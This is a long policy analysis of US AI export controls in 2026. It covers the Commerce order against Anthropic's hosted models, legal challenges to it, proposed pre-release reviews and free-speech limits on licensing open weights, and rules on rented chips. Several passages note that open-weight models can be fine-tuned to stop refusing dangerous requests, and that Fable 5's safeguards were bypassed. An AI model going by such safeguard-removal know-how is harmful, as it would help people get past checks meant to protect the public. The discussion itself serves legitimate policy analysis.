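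Commerce could answer that a model's replies gradually reveal the model to a rival that uses them for distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distilling its models. *Harvard Law Review* compares distillation to working backwards from object code to source code, which is also possible with enough effort, yet the deemed export rule leaves object code out. The comparison counters Commerce's argument only for foreigners inside the United States, since sending object code abroad is an export. For users abroad, a simpler reply is that distillation produces a different model with its own weights. Stopping someone from collecting millions of answers for distillation may be good policy, but that doesn't mean one ordinary question exports the model.

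The order also conflicts with BIS's advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014, which found that hosted services do not involve an export of software. In a third opinion, from 2011, BIS advised that a cloud provider does not make a deemed export when a foreign administrator works on systems holding a customer's controlled data, because the provider is not the exporter of that data. All three opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown.

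The 2011 opinion is as narrow as the other two, since it concerned customers' files, not the provider's own product. Even so, Commerce appears to have assumed that it could depart from advice that BIS had left in place for years.

### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed it in January 2026, but it was still pending on 30 June, so BIS had to act without it. It doesn't seem to have become law since. When BIS acted to restrict Chinese companies' use of rented chips in November, it required a licence for the chips in the data centre rather than for renting them.

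Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. That inference is sensible but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about what existing law covers, and a vote by one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The advisory opinions strengthen the inference, because BIS had taken the same view of its powers before there was any dispute about Anthropic.

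### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with staff in Canada, filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* (No. 1:26-cv-02225) in the federal court in Washington, DC, on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was integral to its platform, and asked for a preliminary injunction. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Legion also asked the court to cancel the order and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

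Legion mainly argues that Commerce exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, for much the same reasons as above. It also invokes the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which courts review agencies' decisions, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from that kind of review. Legion would probably do better to argue that Commerce had no power to issue the order at all, an argument courts will sometimes consider even when the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply.

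A third argument relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions. The act bars the President from using it to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films, and Legion argues that this category also includes Fable 5 and its answers. But Lutnick did not rely on that act, and *Harvard Law Review* notes that the EAR have no equivalent limit. The argument would matter more if the government tried to justify a future order under its sanctions powers.

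There is no reported ruling in the case. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that Commerce may impose a similar order again. It has some evidence, since Lutnick had reserved the right to adjust the restrictions, and Kessler told Congress in July that BIS still had "tools at our disposal" for developers who do not follow the administration's voluntary review of new models.

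HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may get a company a faster and better result than litigation. That is probably true for one company with a product offline. But if every developer settles, no court will rule on whether such orders are lawful, and Commerce can keep sending them.

### What a letter could do to an open-weight release

Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a model that is as good at hacking as Mythos 5, and BIS sends it a letter the week before release. The weights are still private, so they are subject to the EAR, and BIS could require a licence before the developer sends them to a foreign partner. This would be a more ordinary use of export law than the Anthropic order, because the partner would receive the weights themselves.

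It is less clear whether the letter could also forbid the public upload. On one view, an upload sends a controlled file to every foreigner who downloads it, and the developer needs a licence because the file is still controlled when the upload begins. On the other, the published exclusion permits the upload, and § 744.22(b) covers only items that are subject to the EAR. The encryption rules support the second view, because BIS would hardly have needed a special provision on posting encryption software if every upload of an unpublished file already counted as an export. A ban on publishing would also raise free speech questions that a ban on a private sale does not.

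The letter might work whatever a court would eventually decide, because a developer facing criminal penalties would probably delay the release, just as Anthropic shut down its models within hours. Limiting downloads to Americans would not get around the order, because the developer would have to check every downloader's nationality, and the file would then probably not count as published. In an article against blanket bans on software exports, Just Security similarly argued that identity checks would destroy the core of open access.

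A letter comes too late once a model's weights are public. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because it ran only on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot withdraw the published copies, which are outside the EAR. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can work after publication only at the right chokepoints. Companies that host the model may not be one of them, because if the weights are no longer subject to the EAR, it is hard to see how letting a foreigner use them through a website could be an export of a controlled item.

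Under the June order's reasoning, Commerce could therefore cut foreigners off from a closed model with safeguards and monitoring, but not from an equally capable open model whose users can remove the safeguards. The House members had also asked whether open-weight models with similar abilities remained unrestricted.

Foreign developers saw a commercial opening. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as a model that any business could download and run on its own hardware. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as free from the risk of export controls. Z.ai can't have built a model in a day, so only the timing and the advertising could have been a response to the order. Still, the case for a downloadable model is strong for a foreign company that lost access to Fable 5 overnight,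 because nobody can remotely switch off a model the company has downloaded.

### A general control through 0Y521

Mayer Brown suggests that, instead of private letters, BIS could use the control list's 0Y521 category, which temporarily covers items that BIS wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. The Y stands for the type of item, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. In January 2020, BIS used 0D521 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images, and required a licence for every destination except Canada.

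| | Is-informed letter | 0Y521 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The company that receives it | Anyone exporting an item that fits the description |
| Who can read it | The recipient, unless someone leaks it | The public |
| Agreement of other departments | Not needed, according to Kessler | Defense and State must agree |
| Duration | Until Commerce withdraws it | One year, unless BIS extends it or writes a permanent entry |
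| Published weights | Not covered | Not covered, unless BIS changes the published exclusion |

With a public entry, a developer could find out before launch whether its model needed a licence, and rivals with similar models would face the same rule. But BIS would have to describe the dangerous models in technical terms, whereas in a letter it can simply name the model. A compute threshold would have the weaknesses of 4E091, and a test of hacking ability would require BIS to decide how to measure that ability and what level should require a licence.

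A 0Y521 entry for weights would also not settle the dispute about hosted access, because hosted customers never receive the weights. To control their access, BIS would have to redefine what counts as an export, and the courts might ask whether it can do so without the Remote Access Security Act.

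## Government approval before weights are published, and the free speech limits

An export order can keep a model's weights from spreading only while the developer still holds them privately. Several proposals in Washington would therefore require powerful models to be tested before release, and would let the government block them. No federal law requires this yet, but the government runs a voluntary review, and members of Congress put forward three major bills in the second half of 2026. Any compulsory scheme would raise a constitutional question that hardly arises for chips, because publishing weights may count as speech, which the government can rarely forbid in advance.

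### What a developer would have to do

A developer planning an open-weight release would give evaluators the finished weights, or supervised access to them, and wait for their report before publishing. The tests would have to be harsher than for a hosted model, which evaluators can test together with its classifiers and monitoring. Anyone who downloads weights can run them without those protections and can fine-tune the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Evaluators would need to remove the refusals themselves, and probably train the model further on, say, virology papers, to find out how much it could help a determined user. The developer would then have to publish exactly the file that the evaluators had tested.

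Timing matters more for open weights because a wrong approval is permanent. If evaluators wrongly approve a hosted model, the developer can switch it off once someone notices the mistake. A wrong refusal only delays either kind of release, since the government can reverse it. The government can therefore reasonably demand more evidence before an open-weight release than before a hosted one, even for the same model. After researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could strengthen them for every user at once. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could have issued a safer version, but nobody would have had to switch to it.

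The check also has to come before any copy leaves the developer's control. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and someone posted the files publicly about a week later. A developer could still sell hosted access for a few months, watch how people misuse the model, and publish the weights only if the problems were small. Even then, nobody can predict what users will be able to do with the same weights three years later, with better tools and fine-tuning methods. Evaluators can retest a hosted model as these methods improve, and the developer can act on the results.

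### The voluntary review

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (the most capable ones), according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter, which was binding.

CBS News reported that the White House finalised the framework for the reviews in August but had not published it by 10 September. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). Conner notes that outsiders therefore could not find out, for example, which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

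The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models made by US companies. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described the exemption in August and added that the White House had no plans to release the text. Without the text, it is hard to know whether the exemption covers, for example, a company that sells hosted access first and publishes the weights six months later, or an American company's derivative of a Chinese model.

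The exemption fits the administration's support for open models in its AI Action Plan. It is odd as a safety measure, because it waives the check for the only kind of release that can't be undone. The best defence is that the most capable American models are closed, so reviewers see new dangers in those models first. This holds only as long as American companies keep their leading models closed. A developer whose closed model might do badly in the review could also avoid it by publishing the weights, though giving them away would be expensive.

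Conner's title calls the arrangement "de facto" licensing. The term seems fair for closed models, because a developer that refuses a review risks a letter like the one Anthropic received. The White House has kept adding demands. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. While the framework stays secret, the public can't tell what counts as passing or whether two companies got the same treatment.

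### Three bills in Congress

According to Hashim and colleagues, all three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ on who tests the models and whether developers need permission before a release.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
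|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators placed inside the companies |
| What developers must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before each release of an advanced model | Government safety standards, tested before internal or external use |
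| What the government can block | Dangerous models | Any advanced model without approval | Models that the Commerce Secretary finds unacceptably dangerous |

Hashim and colleagues do not mention open weights in their comparison, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act do not mention them in their announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In ordinary English, publishing weights is a release, so a ban on unapproved releases would cover it unless the law made an exception.

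In an earlier bill, from 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing programme in the Energy Department. The bill would explicitly bar developers from deploying a covered model, "including open-source release", without complying with the programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to hand over weights, code and training data on request. MONITOR goes further in one respect, because it would require developers to get approval as well as cooperate with the tests.

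Of the three current bills, MONITOR would change an open-weight developer's position most directly, because the upload itself would need approval. The SAFE AI Act has the advantage that its evaluators would test models before the company uses them internally, when the weights are still private and the company may not have decided how to release them. But most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months, and developers could publish many models in that time. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. These powers would work against a hosted model at any time, but would be most useful against an open-weight model before the upload.

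The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could matter as much to open-weight developers as its approval process. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The developer of a closed model can watch for such behaviour and stop it, but an open-weight developer can't monitor downloaded copies, and downloaders will have altered many of them. If the original developer is liable for what altered copies do, few companies will want to publish, even with approval. But if the rule exempts altered copies, a downloader could end the developer's liability with an hour of fine-tuning. A workable rule would probably have to base liability on whether the alteration caused the harm.

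The original version of the FRONTIER Act would have put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of writing the rules and licensing the independent verifiers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Duties would have varied with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). That would help a small company or university that publishes a fine-tuned model, but it leaves a gap if a small developer makes a very capable open-weight model more dangerous. In 4E091, BIS dealt with derivatives by measuring the additional training. That approach would not help much here, because removing safeguards takes very little training.

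The July text, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), also limits what counts as a catastrophic risk. It excludes information that a model provides if similar information is publicly accessible "from a source other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose model). A developer could defend a new model by pointing to a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not by pointing to an open-weight model that already gives them. BIS had done nearly the reverse in 4E091, which exempted closed models once open ones had matched them. The July definition would stop developers from using each open release to justify the next, slightly more dangerous one. It could also lead the government to block a model that adds nothing to what people can already download.

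Trahan has since revised the bill. Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the July version with her, has not formally joined the new one, and only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties.

### Prior restraint and the encryption cases

*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. The most obvious obstacle to an approval requirement is the First Amendment's protection of free speech, particularly the rule against prior restraint.

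A prior restraint stops someone from publishing, rather than punishing them afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified the restraint. The argument against requiring approval for open weights is that developers would need permission before they publish. If weights are speech, that is a prior restraint, and the government will usually lose. It is hard to dispute that a licensing bill like MONITOR requires such permission, so the argument depends on whether weights are speech.

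The closest precedents concern encryption programs, which the government once controlled much more tightly than it does now. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, but officials told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled two to one in his favour. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations, so the licence requirement was a prior restraint on speech. They held it unconstitutional because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for the whole process, and didn't provide for proper review by a court.

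*Bernstein* is weaker authority than its reputation suggests. The full appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the encryption rules before a rehearing took place. The majority had also limited its ruling to source code and remarked that much software is not expressive.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. BIS allowed him to export a printed book chapter containing such code but required a licence for the electronic version, a distinction that survives in the EAR. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Because code also makes a computer do things, the court said that the government could regulate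 it under a more lenient test, known as intermediate scrutiny. The court returned the case to the trial judge without deciding whether the licence requirement was lawful.

Under intermediate scrutiny, a rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. Governments often pass this test. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court in New York upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech, but found that the order was aimed at what the program did.

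### Are weights like source code?

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the First Amendment does not generally protect distributing weights. People use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. A cryptographer can learn how Bernstein's method works by reading his program, but a researcher learns almost nothing by reading a file of a trillion numbers.

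Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* applies similar reasoning to a law against distributing dangerous models. Such a law would restrict weights because of the dangerous abilities they provide, and weights generally express nothing. Courts have upheld restrictions of this kind even on source code, so restrictions on weights should be easier to defend.

But weights can't lose First Amendment protection just because nobody can read them. A digital recording is also a long list of numbers nobody can read, and the First Amendment protects music. Rozenshtein's side can reply that a recording always plays the song somebody performed, whereas a model produces answers its developer never wrote or imagined. This is a good reply to the claim that weights are the developer's own message.

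Another article in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models have a clear claim to be pure speech because they are models of expressive activity, made from human expression. Regulations would then face strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling interest and choose the least restrictive way to serve it. The article accepts that lawmakers could still regulate AI systems if they were precise about what they were regulating. The weak point in the argument is the inference that a model is speech because it is made from human expression. A spam filter also learns from human writing, and few people would call its weights speech.

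A better argument for protection is that published weights can be part of a scientific exchange, as Bernstein's program was. Researchers use them to test a developer's claims, look for hidden behaviour inside the model, and build on it. But most of these researchers learn by running the model or measuring its internal activity, which makes the weights seem more like a laboratory instrument than a journal article.

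Free speech law can give some protection to a tool that people use to speak, even if the tool is not itself speech. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper. Many people now write with language models, so a licensing scheme that covered every open-weight model would restrict their speech too. The first *Lawfare* article recognises this concern about tools for expression. A scheme limited to a handful of models with proven dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens, would leave writers with plenty of alternatives.

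Courts seem more likely to treat weights as mainly functional, or to apply intermediate scrutiny, than to treat them as pure speech. No appeals court decision on source code settles the question. A developer with a sympathetic case, such as a university publishing a model for medical research, might do better than a large company.

### A licence with procedural protections

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any scheme for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though he thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech. Such a scheme might survive however the courts decide that question, and the protections would be useful to developers even if the Constitution didn't require them.

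The usual model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that, within a short, fixed period, a censor must either grant the licence or go to court itself to prove that the film is unprotected. The court must then rule promptly.

Applied to weights, this might mean that a developer submits a model and the regulator has 45 days to test it and either approve the release or ask a judge to stop it. The judge hears both sides within a few weeks, in private if the evidence itself would teach someone to make a weapon. The regulator must prove that the model meets the law's definition of danger, such as giving an untrained person substantial help with a biological weapon.

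Commerce's June letter to Anthropic had none of these protections. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft, discussed by the Senate's leading negotiators, that comes closer to providing them. The government could block certain advanced models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. But the company would have to start the lawsuit, while *Freedman* put that burden on the censor. A small open-weight developer may give up a release because it can't afford to sue.

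Someone worried about dangerous models could object that deadlines favour release. Proper testing includes removing a model's safeguards and training it further on dangerous subjects, which may take longer than the law allows, and evaluators may be short of staff. The law might also let the developer go ahead if the evaluator misses the deadline. That default is tolerable for a hosted model, because the evaluator can finish testing and ask for the model to be withdrawn, but open weights can't be recalled once they are published. One solution is to let the regulator ask a judge for a short extension if early test results justify one.

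The government would also bear the burden of proving that a new model is dangerous before anyone has used it outside a laboratory. It could argue that publication is irreversible, but that was also true of the Pentagon Papers, and the government lost that case. It would need test results showing a serious and specific danger.

Supporters of open models would object that good procedure doesn't fix a vague standard. If the law lets an official block whatever seems "unacceptably dangerous", a quick hearing only speeds up the review of the official's guess. Licensing also tends to spread, so a law that starts with a few large companies could end up covering the thousands of people who publish fine-tuned versions of existing models, most of whom have no lawyers. The law would therefore need a precise definition of danger and an explicit exemption for ordinary derivatives.

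The objection that foreign developers would keep publishing is harder to answer. An American licensing rule would not stop Moonshot or Z.ai from posting weights in China. Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government has to show that its rule would materially reduce the harm, and it would struggle to do so if anyone could download an equally capable Chinese model. It could try to restrict those downloads too, but Americans who want to use the models would then raise free speech objections.

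## Controls on chips and rented computing

A Chinese laboratory can publish its weights without American permission, but the chips it would most like to use to train them are American designs. BIS limits which of these chips Chinese companies may buy, and on 19 November 2026 it began to limit how many they may rent in other countries. Both limits affect open-weight models because Chinese companies publish many of the best ones, although neither limit was written for such models.

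### Chip limits before November 2026

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for exports to China of chips that exceeded set limits on computing speed and on how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections. BIS tightened the controls in October 2023, and the new limits covered the H800 too. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), by the law firm Cleary, describes more rules issued around the change of administration. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip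 that Nvidia had designed for China, in April 2025 and agreed to let them resume that summer. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, on certain conditions.

### Renting instead of buying

Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't get a licence to buy an advanced chip could often rent one abroad. The law firm Wiley traces this to BIS's 2009 and 2014 letters on hosted computing (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

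ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, used this. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a deal between ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring, and the British company Nscale, which runs a data centre in Norway. Spring accounted for 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale did not directly mention ByteDance in its filings for an American stock market listing.

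The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the new rule's purpose as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. This is a fair description of the rule's effect, although the licence is for the chips.

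Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an advanced AI chip now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use it to supply "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Sellers and data centres have to investigate who owns and controls their customers, so a contract through a subsidiary like Spring doesn't avoid the rule. BIS will consider applications case by case.

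The licence requirement can also arise years after the sale. Suppose a Norwegian data centre buys 5,000 chips for European customers and later signs up a Chinese laboratory. The chips don't move, but under the EAR a change in an item's use can be an in-country transfer, so the operator would need a licence before starting the new contract. Morrison Foerster note that this holds even if the operator had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server makes no difference, because the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content doesn't apply.

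Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If they carry on without one, BIS says they will "face future export restrictions". BIS probably chose this wording because an operator who merely continues an old contract is not obviously exporting or transferring anything. BIS might therefore struggle to prove a violation, but it can refuse the operator's next order of chips. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable.

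ByteDance could benefit a good deal from the exemption for commercial recommender systems, since TikTok uses one to choose which videos to show. The exemption is also hard to police, because a customer can switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model within a day.

Data centres inside the United States appear to be another gap. If Nvidia sells a chip to an operator in Virginia, the chip stays in the country, so under the ordinary definitions there is no export for BIS to license, no matter who later rents the chip. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap if Congress passes it.

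### How much computing is "significant"

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

TPP = 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

About 760 H100s therefore reach the threshold. The newer B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so about 330 are enough. ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway would be at six times the threshold.

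A customer can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work across connected sites. Morrison Foerster explain that data centres count together if operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. Unlinked sites count separately. It is less clear whether several small customers at one site count together. BIS writes of computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster write of "companies". An operator with ten small Chinese customers would be wise to add them together until BIS clarifies this.

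TPP measures how fast the chips are, regardless of how long they run. A laboratory that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, while one that rents 1,000 for a week exceeds it, even though the first gets about 36 times as much computing.

### Chip time for one training run

Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train by the formula C = 6ND, shows what the threshold allows. Chips run well below their peak speed during training because they spend much of the time waiting for data. A realistic rate for an H100 is 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of its peak. The run then takes

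(3 × 10^24) ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 7.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds

or about 2.1 million chip-hours. A thousand chips would finish it in 87 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the rent would be about $4 million.

Figures from the Chinese company DeepSeek suggest that this estimate is about right. Its open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 needed slightly more training compute than Kimi K2, and the model's technical report (2024) gives a total of 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s.

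The table compares three jobs at the same rate of useful work. The fine-tuning job trains a model with 32 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of new data.

| Job | Operations | Chip-hours | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a medium-sized open model | 1.9 × 10^22 | 13,000 | 18 hours |
| Training a model like Kimi K2 | 3 × 10^24 | 2.1 million | 114 days |
| Training at the former 4E091 threshold | 10^26 | 69 million | 10 years |

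A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a model like Kimi K2 on rented chips in under four months without exceeding the threshold, but it could not realistically reach 10^26 operations that way. Like the threshold in 4E091, this one is fixed, so it will become less restrictive as training methods improve.

The final training run also uses only a small part of the computing a laboratory needs. Researchers first test different architectures, data mixtures and training settings, and many of these experiments fail. DeepSeek excluded these experiments from its figure of 2.8 million chip-hours. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that final runs of released models accounted for a minority of that spending. A laboratory with one small cluster can complete a run whose design it already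 knows, but will take much longer to find a better design.

Serving users can take even more chips. Reading or generating one token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 6.4 × 10^10 for Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters. If users sent and received a trillion tokens a day, the service would perform as many operations as the whole training run every 47 days. Chips usually run less efficiently when serving users than when training. At 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, the service would need about 7,400 chips running continuously, nearly ten times the threshold.

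### How the rule reaches open weights

BIS aimed the rule at both training and running advanced models. The rule applies if Moonshot rents 5,000 H100s in Norway to serve its own customers. A Norwegian company that downloads Moonshot's published weights and sells access to them on its own account shouldn't need a licence under this part of the rule, because it is supplying computing power to its own customers, not to Moonshot.

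Publishing a Chinese model's weights therefore lets it reach foreign users on chips that its developer can't rent. This gives Chinese companies a new reason to release open weights, but the release doesn't fund their next model, because an independent host typically keeps the revenue. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training to China and keep using chips abroad to serve users. To serve users from abroad on a large scale themselves, the laboratories would need licences or many small, unconnected clusters. Open weights would let other companies host the models instead.

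The rule does not affect weights already online. It can only reduce the number, size or quality of future releases by making chips scarcer for the companies that train the models.

### Evidence on Chinese releases

Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases. It expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). People who rely on Moonshot's open weights would then wait at least twice as long for each major release.

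This is the most specific evidence so far, but it describes an extreme case. Moonshot could keep some foreign capacity by staying below the threshold or getting a licence. If its releases become less frequent, it might also make each one a larger improvement, so doubling the time between them would not necessarily halve its rate of progress.

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind their competitors. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes pressure from the government and American AI companies. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule. This shows that cloud companies and their customers took the rule seriously within weeks,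 but some of the delayed business may return with a licence.

The predictions about models cannot be tested yet, because the rule is a few weeks old and a training run takes months. Even if Chinese releases slow down in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay comes from the chip rule, because American developers are also cracking down on distillation, and that could slow the same laboratories.

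The record since 2022 doesn't settle the matter either. Chinese companies released many strong open-weight models under the earlier controls, so those controls did not stop them. But for much of that time the companies could still buy weaker Nvidia chips and rent better ones abroad, and some got restricted chips illegally. Nobody has seen how they would do if all three sources were cut off.

### Slower rivals or more efficient ones

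Supporters of chip controls can cite Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. A laboratory with fewer chips runs fewer experiments, waits longer for results and has less capacity for paying customers, all of which slow the development of its next model.

Opponents also often cite DeepSeek, arguing that scarcity made it more efficient and that the controls therefore produced a stronger competitor. The H800's connections were slower than the H100's, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote low-level code to move data between chips while other calculations were running. They also trained with 8-bit numbers where they could, and built a model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token.

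Scarcity probably did encourage some of this work, particularly the code for slower connections. But efficiency also helps companies with plenty of chips, since it saves money and allows larger models. DeepSeek published its methods, so an American laboratory could use them on many more chips. The efficiency gains therefore mean that controls harm Chinese developers less than a simple count of chips would suggest, but not that those developers are better off with fewer chips.

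The controls may have a more serious drawback later. Chinese laboratories that can't count on Nvidia have a reason to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which then get the revenue and feedback they need to improve their chips. If this produces good Chinese chips within a few years, the United States will have gained some delay but lost much of its influence over Chinese training. Whether the delay is worth that loss depends on how fast AI is advancing, because a year's delay matters more when each year brings large gains.

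Efficient open-weight models benefit people outside both countries. A model that needs fewer chips to run suits a hospital or university with one server, whatever the developer's reason for making it efficient.

### Smuggling and the Nvidia affair

Smugglers typically buy chips through a company in a third country, lie to the seller about who will use them, and send them on to China. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million. The servers had gone to Malaysia, and officials suspected that they contained restricted Nvidia chips and that Malaysia was not their final destination. That December, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company had pleaded guilty to its part in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said people in the scheme had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented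 brand.

Court cases reveal only the smugglers who get caught. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, gives a much larger figure: restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. That is roughly 750,000 to a million chips if each accounts for 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. The two estimates cover different periods, and both depend on incomplete information. If the true number is even half the larger estimate, smuggled chips give Chinese developers far more computing than the 760 H100s they may rent at one site without a licence.

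US officials suspect Singapore-based Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange $12 billion of chip deals between the two companies, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

Before 19 November, a Singapore company could buy chips for a data centre in Southeast Asia and lawfully rent them to Chinese customers, so a large sale to Megaspeed is not in itself proof of smuggling. Shipping the chips to China without a licence would have been illegal. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had looked into Megaspeed and found no sign of diversion.

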